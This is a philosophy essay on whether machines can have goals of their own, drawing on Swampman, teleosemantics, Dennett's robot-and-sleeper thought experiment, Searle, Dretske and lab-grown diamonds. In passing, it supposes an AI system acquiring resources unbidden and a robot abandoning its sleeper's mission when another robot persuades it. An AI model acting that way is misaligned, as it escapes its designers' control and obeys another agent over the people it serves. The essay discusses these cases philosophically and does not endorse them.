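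This may well show that the science of human psychology doesn't cover Swampman. But goals aren't unique to humans. If foxes, bees and people all have them, then having goals doesn't depend on belonging to a particular species, and Swampman might have them even if he isn't human.

Papineau's argument for these wider kinds answers an objection from Peter Schulte, who thinks that history can't explain what beliefs do in the way that water's make-up, H₂O, explains how water behaves. On Schulte's view, what a belief does now depends on how the brain is now, and Swampman's brain does exactly the same things as an ordinary person's.

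Papineau replies that there is something else to explain, namely why certain features usually occur together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop. They didn't inherit this combination from a common ancestor. It recurs because selection repeatedly favoured whatever helped animals to catch insects in flight. Systems that represent the world also share a group of features:

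- They have inner states that stand in for outer conditions and guide behaviour suited to them.
- They usually have a whole range of such states, for example for prey in different directions.
- They recognise the same thing from many angles and in different lights.
- They build up complex representations from simpler ones, such as representations of edges.
- They adjust through learning.

Complex eyes have evolved dozens of times, so common descent doesn't explain why their features occur together. Papineau thinks shared selective pressures explain it. He concludes that representing the world requires a history of selection, because whatever explains why members of a kind share their features is also what makes something a member of that kind.

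The comparison with swallows also shows an oddity in the argument. On Papineau's view, nothing is an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it to be one. If lightning assembled an exact duplicate of a swallow, it could spend all summer catching flies without being an aerial insectivore. One can use the term that way, but doing so wouldn't change what the duplicate does.

The argument also has a problem as a defence of premise 1. Engineers who want a robot to act on what its camera detects often give it edge detection, recognition from different angles and some form of learning, for much the same reason that natural selection favoured these features in animals. The need to fit behaviour to circumstances may therefore explain the combination, even though natural selection and engineers meet that need in different ways. If so, a kind defined by its common cause could include robots.

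Defenders of the thought experiment have also found a use for Swampman that doesn't require him to be an example of a mind. Researchers learn which features of a worm a toad relies on by showing it pieces of cardboard, even though cardboard isn't prey. In the same way, we can remove Swampman's history and see whether psychology still works. Suppose one laboratory receives Davidson and another receives Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both test their subject's memory, scan his brain and build models to predict what he will do. There seems to be no reason why the models of Swampman should be any worse. The second laboratory would be wrong about how its subject got his brain, but not about how the brain works. If its explanations mention what he is trying to do, they don't seem to depend on his past. This is probably the most persuasive use of Swampman, and comparisons with water don't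 answer it.

### Swampmen that really existed

Papineau admitted in 2001 that actual Swampmen would be a serious threat to his theory. He said scientists could perhaps disregard a few for simplicity, but if there were many, the theory would be false. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that many Swampmen have existed.

There must have been a first creature that represented anything. Peters calls a candidate C1. A random mutation gives C1 a new inner state that responds to something in her surroundings and makes her behave in a useful way, so she lives longer and passes the mutation on to many offspring, who behave as she does. On the standard version of teleosemantics, the offspring's state represents something because it has been through a round of selection, but C1's state represents nothing. C1 is therefore in Swampman's position, although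 she has parents and could actually have existed. The same is true of the first creature with each later type of representation.

Appealing to gradual evolution doesn't help, because one step, however small, was the first to produce a representation. C1 isn't an exact duplicate of her offspring, but Peters thinks it is enough that the state does the same thing in all of them. Peters also mentions a problem that Graham Macdonald raised in 1989. If the state represents nothing in C1, representing something can't have helped her survive. Selection would then have favoured a state that represented nothing, and it is unclear how merely surviving could turn it into one that represents something.

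A defender of the historical theory can accept all this. Any property that depends on repetition will be missing the first time. A family eating goose at Christmas for the first time isn't following a tradition, even if every later dinner is the same. The defender can also say that most new mutations affect systems that selection has already shaped, so a new way of detecting snakes might get its purpose from an older mechanism for escaping them. This would make actual Swampmen much rarer than Peters supposes, though the first one would still have no older mechanism to get a purpose from.

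Still, the theory has the strange consequence that if C1 dodges a predator and her daughter later dodges another in exactly the same way, only the daughter is trying to get away. We expect an animal's goals to help explain what it does, whereas a tradition doesn't have to explain how the first dinner was cooked. Peters probably hasn't refuted the historical theory, but he has shown that its defenders can't dismiss the problem as science fiction.

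### Goals as a matter of present organisation

If history doesn't give Swampman goals, something about his present state has to. There are several theories of what this might be, and they give different results for simple machines. Two useful test cases are a thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and returns to its dock when its battery is low.

In Cummins's theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the whole. The theory applies in the same way to Swampman and the machines. From its first beat, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping, just as the thermostat's metal strip has the function of switching on the boiler and the robot's sensors have the function of detecting walls. But the theory is about parts, and it assigns functions even to clouds, which have no purpose, so it leaves open whether any of the three has a real goal.

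#### The cybernetic account

Another approach looks at the behaviour of the whole system. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published a paper that became a foundation of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes how they explained purposive behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and a target. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. On this account, as on Nagel's, a system has a goal if it keeps moving towards the same end despite disturbances.

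All three systems pass the test, regardless of their origins. Swampman walks round a fallen log to reach dry land, the thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees, and the robot finds its dock even if someone has moved a chair into its path.

The cybernetic account makes goals too easy to have and too hard to fail at. If an electrician wires the thermostat the wrong way round, it will heat a hot room and leave a cold one cold. We would say it was failing to do its job, but it no longer tends towards 20 degrees, so on this account that is no longer its goal and it isn't failing at anything. It is also unclear whether the goal was ever the thermostat's, since the householder chose the temperature. Nahas agrees with earlier critics of cybernetics that a goal has to belong to an agent, and that feedback alone doesn't supply one.

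#### The organisational account

Kant thought that what distinguishes an organism from a watch is that each of its parts is both a means and an end for the others. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno turned a similar idea into a theory of functions in 2009. Roughly, a part of a system has a function if these three conditions hold:

- The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
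- The system's organisation, in turn, helps to produce and maintain the part.
- The system has different parts that contribute in different ways.

A heart pumps blood to the lungs, gut and liver, and these organs supply the heart with oxygen and food. Its thumping sound does nothing for them, so making that sound isn't its function. The third condition excludes a candle flame because, although the flame melts the wax it burns and draws in fresh air, it has no separate parts with different jobs.

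Swampman meets the account's requirement almost at once. Lightning produced his heart, but his body starts to maintain it as soon as his blood flows. The account therefore requires a process that takes some time, but not ancestors. It also implies, more believably, that something is wrong with the duplicate in Lalor's heart attack example, since the rest of its body depends on a heart that is failing to keep it alive.

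The thermostat doesn't pass, because its metal strip helps to keep the room warm, but a warm room doesn't make or repair the strip. The robot does something to keep itself going when it returns to its dock, but charging the battery doesn't renew its wheels, motors or circuits. Those parts would last if someone switched the robot off and left it in a cupboard for a year. An animal's organs, by contrast, exist only because the animal constantly rebuilds them, and they soon decay if it stops.

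The organisational account excludes the robot without appealing to its origin. If lightning assembled an exact duplicate of the robot, the duplicate would have no designer, but the account would exclude it for the same reason. The account would include a machine built by engineers if its parts constantly wore out and it gathered material to make new ones, so that it would fall apart if it stopped working. Jaeger's argument that algorithms lack goals has the same form.

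Self-maintenance may not be enough to explain goals. A bee that stings and dies isn't maintaining itself, and neither is a prisoner on hunger strike. Mossio and his colleagues can treat reproduction as maintaining an organisation that continues from parent to offspring, which may help with the bee, but the prisoner's goal is political. Perhaps only self-maintaining things can have goals, but what those goals are depends on something else. Nahas makes the related criticism that theories of this type explain the physical basis of an organism's purposes but take too narrow a view of what those purposes explain. Nahas suggests that an agent is a system that pursues a whole way of life, of which staying alive is presumably only a part.

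#### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that something really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by taking what he calls the intentional stance towards it. To take this stance, we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

Dennett's intentional stance works as well for Swampman as it did for Davidson. It would also work for a lectern, if we supposed that the lectern wanted to stay where it was, but Dennett pointed out that this tells us nothing new. The stance is only slightly more useful for a thermostat. We can say that the thermostat wants the room to be warmer, but a description of the switch predicts its behaviour just as well. Dennett put the thermostat at the bottom of a scale that rises gradually to human beings. The robot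 vacuum cleaner is a little higher, because it is easier to predict that it will look for another way to the dock than to calculate what its circuits will do.

An online post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, uses a similar idea to defend a broader version of teleosemantics. In this version, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can best understand them as optimised to match the world, much as the desire to win explains a grandmaster's chess moves. The obvious objection is that nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts. The reply must be that the description only has to fit well, even if no optimisation took place.

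Critics complain that this makes goals depend on how an observer chooses to look at a system, whereas a real goal should belong to the system itself. Dennett answered that the patterns in behaviour are there whether or not anyone notices them. Someone who could predict every movement of Swampman's atoms, but didn't know he was trying to get dry, would have missed something true. This is a good answer for Swampman, whose behaviour is rich and varied, but it is less convincing for the thermostat, where the supposed pattern is hardly more than a switch. Dennett didn't think there was a sharp line between the two.

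### Xenobots

Swampman is hypothetical, but biologists have made living things in forms that never evolved. *Why Experts Can't Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* (Pillay, 2026) describes xenobots, tiny organisms that the biologist Michael Levin helped create from frog cells using designs by AI. They clear microscopic debris and can copy themselves, which these cells don't do in a frog. Levin regards such work as evidence that intelligent behaviour can appear even in very simple systems.

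The cells come from frog embryos. Some xenobots move by contracting heart muscle cells, and others by beating cilia, the tiny hairs that move fluid over a young tadpole's skin. Xenobots can also heal after a cut. When researchers put them in a dish of loose frog cells, the xenobots pushed the cells into heaps, and some heaps developed into new xenobots that could do the same. Unlike in ordinary reproduction, the parent didn't divide or lay eggs. The copying usually stopped after a generation or two, but a C-shaped design that a computer found in simulation kept it going for longer.

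Xenobots are at best partial Swampmen. Their cells have the evolved genes, membranes and repair mechanisms of frogs. A defender of premise 1 can say that the cilia still have the function of moving fluid and that only the arrangement of the cells is new. Selection also shaped some of these arrangements, since a computer found them by keeping the best of many simulated candidates.

No ancestral frog left more offspring because its skin cells could sweep other cells into heaps, so if a xenobot has the goal of making heaps, natural selection didn't give it that goal. A xenobot does copy itself by making heaps, but that alone doesn't show it has the goal, because something that swims in circles through a crowded dish may pile things up without aiming to. Researchers could look for a goal by breaking up a half-built heap or blocking the xenobot's path, and seeing whether it changed course to finish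 the heap.

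## If a designer put the goal there, whose goal is it?

Nobody made Swampman, but a robot vacuum cleaner has makers, who decided that it should clean floors and return to its dock. Even someone who thinks that whether a thing has a goal depends only on how it is now may feel that these goals are the makers' and that the robot only carries them out, as an arrow flies towards a target the archer chose. If so, premise 2 of the origin argument, that engineers put the goals in an engineered system, may alone be enough to show that the goals aren't the system's own.

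### Aristotle's bed

The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who in the *Physics* contrasted things that exist by nature with things that exist by craft. A natural thing contains a source of its own characteristic changes, while an artefact, considered as an artefact, does not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, someone has to repair it. An oak feeds itself, grows and produces more oaks. Those ends belong to the oak, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use beds for that purpose.

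*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* applies this contrast to AI systems, which it treats as complicated artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment. A system may have several such ends, because hardware is the material for a trained model, the model is the material for a product, and people can impose a different end at each level. The paper also uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be so if a certain end is to be achieved. For example, bricks and beams are necessary only if someone wants a house. Similarly, if training rewards long-term planning and the system works where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, even though nobody told it to.

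It is unclear whose goal acquiring resources would then be. It isn't the designers', who may be dismayed by it. The paper treats words such as "pursuit" as descriptions of how the system functions, so perhaps it is nobody's goal. But then we need to know why the same words mean more when we apply them to an oak. Aristotle's answer is that the oak has an inner source of change. That is a fact about the oak as it is now, and an exact duplicate with no past would grow and drop acorns too. The paper allows that AI systems can have rich internal dynamics and even modify themselves, but only within constraints that people have imposed. So its argument that their ends are not their own seems to depend on the fact that people imposed those constraints.

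### Searle and Dretske on borrowed meaning

Philosophers now usually discuss the question in terms of intentionality, which means being about something or directed at something. A belief about Paris has intentionality, and so does a wish for rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the sign "%", which means *percent* because people have agreed to use it that way. The sign has derived intentionality. But people could think about percentages before they agreed on a sign for them, so their thoughts must get their meaning in some other way. Philosophers say these thoughts have original intentionality. The distinction also applies to goals, since they are directed at outcomes.

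*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known case that computers have only derived intentionality. John Searle imagines that he is in a locked room with a set of English rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. He follows the rules so well that people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He thinks that any intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it. He says we describe an automatic door as "knowing" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

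Searle's argument depends on what a machine's physical parts can do now, not on how the machine came to exist. He asks whether a man-made machine could think, and answers that it obviously could if someone built one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He leaves open whether some other chemistry would do. He would presumably say that a brain made in a factory would understand things, and that a digital computer that grew on a tree wouldn't understand anything merely by running its program.

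Fred Dretske's reasons have more to do with the past. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denies that computers even do arithmetic, because they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers. *Machines and the Mental*, his 1985 presidential address to a division of the American Philosophical Association, explains what he thinks they lack. When a police dog smells marijuana in a suitcase, something in its brain indicates marijuana and makes it wag its tail. Dretske thinks this brain state makes the tail move, but the state's meaning doesn't. When Dretske smells marijuana and wags a finger to say so, he thinks his finger moves because of what the state in his brain means.

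Dretske used a doorbell to show how meaning could affect behavior. The ring means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together. People who have experienced this regularity respond to the ring differently from people who haven't, so its meaning helps explain what they do.

The police dog is an awkward example for premise 1, since selection produced dogs and Dretske classes this one with the machines. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that the doorbell example doesn't separate people from dogs. Suppose a dog called Hasso has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen. If his owner starts ringing it only when it rains, the bell now means rain, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen because of the meaning he has come to associate with the bell. Beckermann thinks the same is true of people, who also have to learn what a sign means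 before they can act on it. If he is right, the important difference is whether a system has learned something, which some machines can do.

### The coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett thought that the contrast between our minds and our machines was a mistake. His *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) begins with a machine that seems to have only derived intentionality. A drinks machine contains a device that goes into a certain internal state when it accepts a quarter, the US 25-cent coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, and we call that a mistake. But nothing in the device itself makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and discs. It is a quarter detector because its makers and owners want quarters.

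Now someone moves the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary drinks machines can't distinguish them. In the United States the device made a mistake if it accepted a quarter-balboa, but in Panama the mistake is accepting a US quarter, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

It is hard to say when the device's job changes. Suppose it has accepted coins in the United States for ten years and is then moved to Panama. The first coin it accepts there could be a success or a mistake left over from its old job. Dennett agrees with Millikan that this depends on whether someone picked the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for that reason, the first coin is a success. If the device ended up in Panama by accident, accepting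 the first coin means nothing, though someone may soon notice that the device is useful and put it to work.

So a thing's purpose can change after it is made, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that the reason for making it fixes its purpose permanently. But a defender of the origin argument can reply that the device still has no purpose of its own, since it now serves one set of owners' wishes instead of another's. When Dennett brought up vending machines in a discussion with Jerry Fodor, Fodor immediately said they were irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts, so Dennett needed an artefact that was harder to dismiss.

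### The robot and the sleeper

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. If you put it in a fixed building, someone might run a motorway through the site, so you build a giant robot with the capsule inside it.

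You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own decisions. It must find energy and notice dangers in time to avoid them. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It will work out goals you never thought of, some of which may take a century to achieve. It will need to keep track of its own internal states, and could probably tell a visitor what it was planning. Some of its plans may turn out badly for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up your mission for a different one.

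If the robot abandons you for another cause, serving that cause is certainly not your goal. Someone who thinks artefacts have only borrowed goals has to say that the robot merely behaves as if it had a goal, even though we can predict where it will go only by working out what it is after. That position is uncomfortable but not contradictory, and Dennett's argument doesn't depend on its being uncomfortable.

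Instead he compares the robot with us. In 1976 Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't hunt or hide, so they depend on bodies that can, just as the sleeper depends on the robot. And like the robot, people can pursue goals that do nothing for whatever they are supposed to be protecting, for example when they use contraception. If the robot's goals are only on loan because it exists to preserve a sleeper, our goals seem to be on loan too, because we exist to preserve our genes. This leaves two options:

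- A system that exists to preserve something else can still have goals of its own. In that case, the robot's goals can be its own.
- A system that exists to preserve something else has only derived goals. In that case, our goals are derived too.

Dennett thinks our goals are derived but no less real. If he is right, the fact that a machine's goals are derived doesn't show that they aren't real, and the origin argument fails whichever option we choose.

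The dilemma is a problem only for people whose reason for denying that the robot has goals is where its purpose came from. Searle can instead argue that the robot has the wrong sort of hardware, and Jaeger that it doesn't manufacture itself. Neither reason depends on who built the robot or why.

### Does natural selection have anything to lend?

The sleeper wanted something and built the robot to get it, but genes don't want anything and natural selection has no plans. Defenders of original intentionality can therefore say that the comparison fails on the most important point. If nobody meant anything by producing us, there is nothing for our goals to derive from.

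Dennett admits that genes "could not be more stupid", but answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason even though nothing represents that reason. It favoured hearts, for example, because they pump blood. The process looks intelligent because we see its successes, while the designs that failed have disappeared. Dennett thinks that anyone who says eyes are for seeing already accepts such reasons. He concludes that if any intentionality is original, it is natural selection's, and ours derives from it.

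Dennett also uses a logical test. When we report what someone thinks or wants, replacing one name for a thing with another can make a true report false. Sir Walter Scott wrote *Waverley*, but George IV could wonder whether Scott was the author of *Waverley* without wondering whether Scott was Scott. Many philosophers take this as a mark of intentionality, and Dennett argues that reports of what natural selection favours behave the same way. One enzyme that helps to build proteins corrects its own errors, and in living cells a mistake gets through only about once in 3,000 times. The enzyme does not know that its errors are errors, but selection favoured the ability to correct them because they were errors.

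This doesn't show that natural selection has anything like an aim, because ordinary causal explanations make the same kind of distinction. A window has no aims, yet it may break because the ball that hit it was heavy and not because the ball was red, even though the ball was both.

So the defenders seem to be right that natural selection doesn't lend us goals in the way that the sleeper lends the robot a purpose. The robot's purpose comes from a mind, whereas ours comes only from an earlier process. But this helps the origin argument only if it matters whether the source was a mind, and it isn't obvious why it should. If a mindless process had produced an exact duplicate of the robot, the duplicate would look for fuel, form alliances and abandon its passenger in just the same way. A defender has to explain how the fact that an engineer once had plans for the original could deprive it of goals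 that the duplicate has. (The zygote argument, about a person whom someone designed in advance, raises a similar question about human choices.)

### What Dennett's answer costs

Dennett holds that our thoughts have meaning in the same way as the coin detector's states, and he accepts that two interpretations of a thought may therefore fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. For example, many animals, from fish to people, have brain circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, in nature, almost the only thing that looks symmetrical in this way is another animal facing you. The signal from these circuits could mean "symmetrical pattern", "predator" or "someone is looking at you". Dennett thinks that we can give good reasons for preferring one of these interpretations, but that none of them has to be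 the only correct one.

This is harder to accept about people. Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas they have ever come across is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that "glug" too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of that general type. Dennett thinks there is no fact about which they mean, and that they couldn't find one by examining their own thoughts. Kripke was sympathetic to the opposite view, that someone who uses the word "plus" knows directly what he means by it.

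Many people will side with Kripke, but indeterminacy is less of a problem for goals than for the meanings of words. Even if there is no fact about whether the robot is looking for petrol in particular or fuel in general, there may still be a fact about whether it is trying to run out of fuel. Defenders of premise 1 also face indeterminacy, because a history of selection leaves similar questions unsettled, as the dispute over the frog and the fly shows.

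### Can a machine acquire goals of its own?

Dretske wanted mental states to have definite meanings, and he thought that learning could provide them. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske said that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when it is first made. When a robot leaves the workshop, its states have only the functions its engineers assigned, however well they predicted its environment. Once it has spent days or years responding to that environment and learning from the results, some of its states may have functions that nobody assigned.

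If Dretske is right, an engineered system can come to have goals of its own, which is why Butlin could apply his approach to machine learning. But the view has a strange consequence. Suppose that after ten years someone builds an exact duplicate of the robot, including everything it has learned. Both robots set off to find fuel, but on Dretske's view only the older one really wants it, at least until the duplicate has learned something for itself.

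Some animal behaviour would fail the test as well. Soon after hatching, a cuckoo chick looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge. It hasn't learned to do this. Dretske said that beliefs and desires explain only behaviour an animal has acquired during its life, so on his view the chick doesn't want to get rid of the eggs. Dennett replied that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state a natural function, trial and error over the lifetime of a species should be able to as well.

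Fodor objected that no clear line separates the learning period from what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a student whom a teacher trains to use a mental symbol for dogs. Just after the training ends, the student sees a fox, and the symbol occurs. We want to say that the student has mistaken the fox for a dog. But the symbol would also have occurred if the fox had appeared just before the training ended, so we could equally well say that the student had learned a symbol for dogs and foxes and made no mistake.

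A blurred line isn't always a problem, since there are adults even though no child becomes one at an exact moment. The more serious problem is explaining why the student's response to the fox is a mistake at all. The natural answer is that the teacher meant the symbol to stand for dogs, but then the symbol gets its meaning from the teacher's intentions. If the student is a robot, its intentionality is therefore still derived.

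The robot can sometimes learn from its mistakes without anyone correcting it. If it keeps trying to draw power from dead cables, its battery runs down, and it can learn from that. A critic could say that a flat battery counts as failure only because engineers built the robot to avoid one. But an empty stomach is bad for a fox partly because foxes evolved to avoid starving, so the objection leads back to Dennett's comparison between the robot and us.

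### Where a goal came from and whom it serves

Another reason for thinking that a machine's goals aren't its own is that the machine works for us. This comes up in *Language, Understanding, and the Gap Between Designed and Evolved Minds* (2026), where the blogger jerlich published a conversation with the AI model Claude. Claude said that an evolved creature's representations serve its own survival, whereas "My representations serve your needs". When jerlich suggested that Claude lacked autonomy because it was derived, Claude dropped the distinction between being designed and serving others, and treated them as aspects of one fact.

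Where a goal came from, whom it serves and who has it are separate questions. A goal's origin is fixed, but whom it serves can change, and we can't tell from either who has it. A reed warbler feeds the chick in its nest because its ancestors left more offspring by feeding theirs. If the chick is a cuckoo, the warbler's efforts serve the cuckoo, but the warbler is still the one trying to feed the chick. A sheepdog's urge to herd came from breeders and serves the shepherd, but the dog has the urge and strains at the lead when it sees sheep.

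The same may be true of the robot. Suppose the capsule fails in 2250 and the sleeper dies. The robot can't detect this, so it keeps looking for fuel and avoiding danger. Its mission came from the sleeper but no longer serves the sleeper or anyone else. Perhaps the robot never had any goals, but if anything is still trying to find fuel in 2251, it can only be the robot.

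## What do lab-grown diamonds show?

In the gem trade, a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory, while an artificial diamond is a fake, perhaps a piece of glass. The philosopher John Haugeland drew on this distinction in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), quoted on Wikipedia's *Talk:Synthetic intelligence*, to suggest that "synthetic intelligence" might be a better name for the field. Intelligence made in a laboratory might likewise be real intelligence. This is an answer to people who doubt that a machine could have goals of its own simply because they assume that anything people build in place of a natural thing is an imitation, like a silk rose.

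Others have made the same point with other gems. David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel write in *Computational Intelligence and Knowledge* (1998) that a synthetic pearl may not be natural but is still a real pearl. Law's *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence* (1994) uses rubies. Poole and Mackworth later set the idea out more carefully in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, where they separate the distinction between real and fake from that between natural and artificial. A tsunami caused by exploding a bomb in the ocean would be artificial but real, and it would still flood the coast. A mirage that looks like a tsunami is natural but fake.

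Haugeland was writing about intelligence, but his comparison works equally well for goals. Someone who accepts the origin argument thinks a robot's goals differ from a fox's as glass differs from diamond. Haugeland's comparison raises the possibility that the difference is more like that between a lab-grown diamond and a mined one.

### Two ways to grow a diamond

Mined diamonds formed deep in the earth, some of them three billion years ago, and volcanoes carried them towards the surface. GIA's *Is There a Difference Between Natural and Laboratory-Grown Diamonds?* explains how manufacturers now grow them, usually in less than a month. (GIA, the Gemological Institute of America, grades and identifies gems.)

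One method imitates the conditions underground. A press squeezes a capsule of graphite at 1,300 to 1,600°C, under the same pressure that rock exerts at a depth of 150 to 190 kilometres. Molten metal in the capsule dissolves the graphite, and the carbon crystallises on a small diamond seed at the cooler end.

The other method, chemical vapour deposition, has almost nothing in common with the way diamonds form underground. The manufacturer puts diamond seeds in a chamber and pumps in hydrogen and a carbon-rich gas, typically methane. Microwaves break up the gas, and carbon atoms settle on the seeds in layers, while the hydrogen stops them from forming graphite. Many of the stones come out brownish, and the manufacturer heats them to remove the colour.

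Both methods produce the same material as a mined diamond, nearly pure carbon with its atoms in a cubic arrangement. The stones have essentially the same chemical, physical and optical properties, and a jeweller can't tell them apart by eye or with an old-fashioned diamond tester. The second method is more useful for Haugeland's purposes, because stones grown from gas are diamonds even though they haven't been through anything like the natural process. If every lab-grown diamond came from a press, someone could say that the stones were real only because they had been through a speeded-up version of that process.

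### How experts tell the stones apart

Lab-grown diamonds differ slightly from mined ones, most usefully in their nitrogen content. Most mined diamonds contain nitrogen atoms, which gather into clusters over millions of years underground. Only about 1% of mined diamonds are type II, meaning that infrared light reveals no nitrogen in them. Colourless lab-grown diamonds are all type II, because manufacturers keep out nitrogen, which would turn them yellow.

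Many screening devices make use of this by passing stones that show signs of clustered nitrogen and referring the rest for further tests. Suppose a dealer has 1,000 colourless stones, of which 100 are lab-grown. All 100 lack nitrogen, and so do about 9 of the 900 mined stones, so the device refers about 109 stones, most of them lab-grown. If only one of the 1,000 were lab-grown, the device would refer about 11 stones, and 10 of them would be mined. A lack of nitrogen is therefore a clue to a stone's origin, but its reliability depends on how common lab-grown stones are.

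Laboratories look for other clues in the stones that the device refers to them. Stones grown from gas often contain a little silicon, which comes from parts of the chamber such as its quartz windows, and ultraviolet light may show the layers in which they grew. Colourless stones from a press usually keep glowing blue-green after the ultraviolet lamp goes off. None of these clues is completely reliable. Silicon occasionally turns up in mined diamonds, and some newer lab-grown stones have too little of it to detect. A low dose of radiation can weaken or remove the glow. Experts still get the right answer by combining several tests.

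This success relies on evidence of a diamond's origin in the crystal, but the origin itself is not part of the diamond's present state. If manufacturers learned to remove every trace, their diamonds would still be lab-grown, because they grew in a lab, although nobody could find this out by examining them. They would also still be diamonds. One stone can therefore have both a historical property (being lab-grown, like being sunburned) and a present-state property (being a diamond, like being hard).

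A few manufacturers have put a cut, mined diamond in a gas-filled chamber and grown more diamond on top of it, to add weight or change the colour. In one such gem, 64% of the finished stone had grown in the chamber, so only about a third of it was natural, though all of it was diamond. When researchers grew colourless layers on mined stones that contained nitrogen, the finished stones passed the standard screening tests, and only more specialised methods revealed the added layer.

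The same caution applies to minds. Selection has left many traces in a fox, and training leaves traces in a neural network. An expert could work out a great deal from these traces about how each came to exist, but that would not settle whether this history is part of what it is to have a goal.

### Two official definitions

Regulators have had to decide what sellers may call these stones. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with misleading advertising, gives advice on this in its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018). From 1956, its definition of a diamond began with "a natural mineral" and went on to describe the carbon and its crystal structure. In 2018, the commissioners voted 5–0 for revised guides that, according to FTC staff, dropped "natural" from the definition. National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the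 Jewelry Guides* (2018) quotes the reason. All diamonds on the market in 1956 came from mines, but laboratories can now make stones with essentially the same properties, and "Thus, they are diamonds."

In India, by contrast, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Jewellery — Consumer Confidence in the Diamond Industry* (IS 19469:2025) allows sellers to use the word "diamond" on its own only for a natural stone. If a stone came from a laboratory, they must say so clearly, and they may not shorten the description to "lab diamond".

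The two authorities disagree about what a customer may assume when a seller says "diamond" and nothing else. They don't disagree about the stones themselves. Both know that lab-grown diamonds are made of carbon atoms in the usual arrangement and were not mined. The Indian bureau even calls them "laboratory-grown diamonds" and lists imitation diamonds separately.

Even that disagreement is smaller than it seems. Sara Yood, who heads the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, a US trade body that advises on the law, told National Jeweler that an unqualified "diamond" still means a natural one in America too. The FTC also says that sellers shouldn't call lab-grown stones "real" or "genuine". Since the agency accepts that these stones are diamonds, the rule seems meant to stop customers from paying for a mined stone and getting a lab-grown one, rather than to describe what diamonds are.

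The gem trade, which Haugeland took as his model of clear usage, can't agree on whether to use his preferred word, "synthetic". The FTC removed it from its list of suggested descriptions because customers were likely to misunderstand it, and warned that a seller who used it to imply that a rival's lab-grown stones weren't actual diamonds would be deceiving people. CIBJO, the World Jewellery Confederation, has since decided that "synthetic" should be the only word for such stones.

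Some disputes about machines and goals may be of this kind. Two people might agree about how a robot works, how it came to exist and what it will do in any situation, but disagree about whether it has goals or only "goal-like states". If that is their only disagreement, they could settle it by talking about "engineered goals", much as jewellers talk about laboratory-grown diamonds. Other disputes are about how systems behave. Boudry expects evolved and engineered systems to differ, for example in whether they try to preserve themselves, and whether he is right doesn't depend on what we call their goals.

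### Why people still care where things came from

Mined diamonds often cost much more than lab-grown ones. Scarcity presumably explains part of the difference, but psychologists have found that people also care about origin for its own sake.

In *The Meaning of "Natural"*, Paul Rozin (2005) asked people to rate how natural various things were before and after changes such as freezing, adding or removing ingredients, domestication and genetic engineering. The ratings depended more on how a thing had been processed than on what it ended up containing. Chemical changes lowered the ratings much more than physical changes did, while mixing water from different natural sources made little difference. Inserting a gene from another species lowered the ratings most. Domestication had a much smaller effect, even though it can alter an animal's body, behaviour and genes far more than a single inserted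 gene does.

Rozin asked people how natural things were, and "natural" at least partly describes how a thing came to be. A diamond's history is therefore relevant to whether it is natural, and considering it doesn't show that the participants were confused. It would be a mistake to infer from "this isn't natural" that "this isn't really a diamond", but Rozin didn't ask them to make that inference. Still, if people pay so much attention to process, they might easily think that an argument that begins with how a machine was built proves more than it does.

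George Newman and Paul Bloom (2012), in *Art and Authenticity*, studied why people value an original artwork more than an identical copy. In five experiments, participants read about imaginary cases in which an original object was duplicated. The experiments varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came about. The results supported two explanations. One is that people treat an original as the record of a creative performance, which a copyist only repeats. The other is that they value an object more if the artist touched it. Newman and Bloom concluded that the preference comes from people's general ideas about art, not just from associations with famous painters or notorious forgeries.

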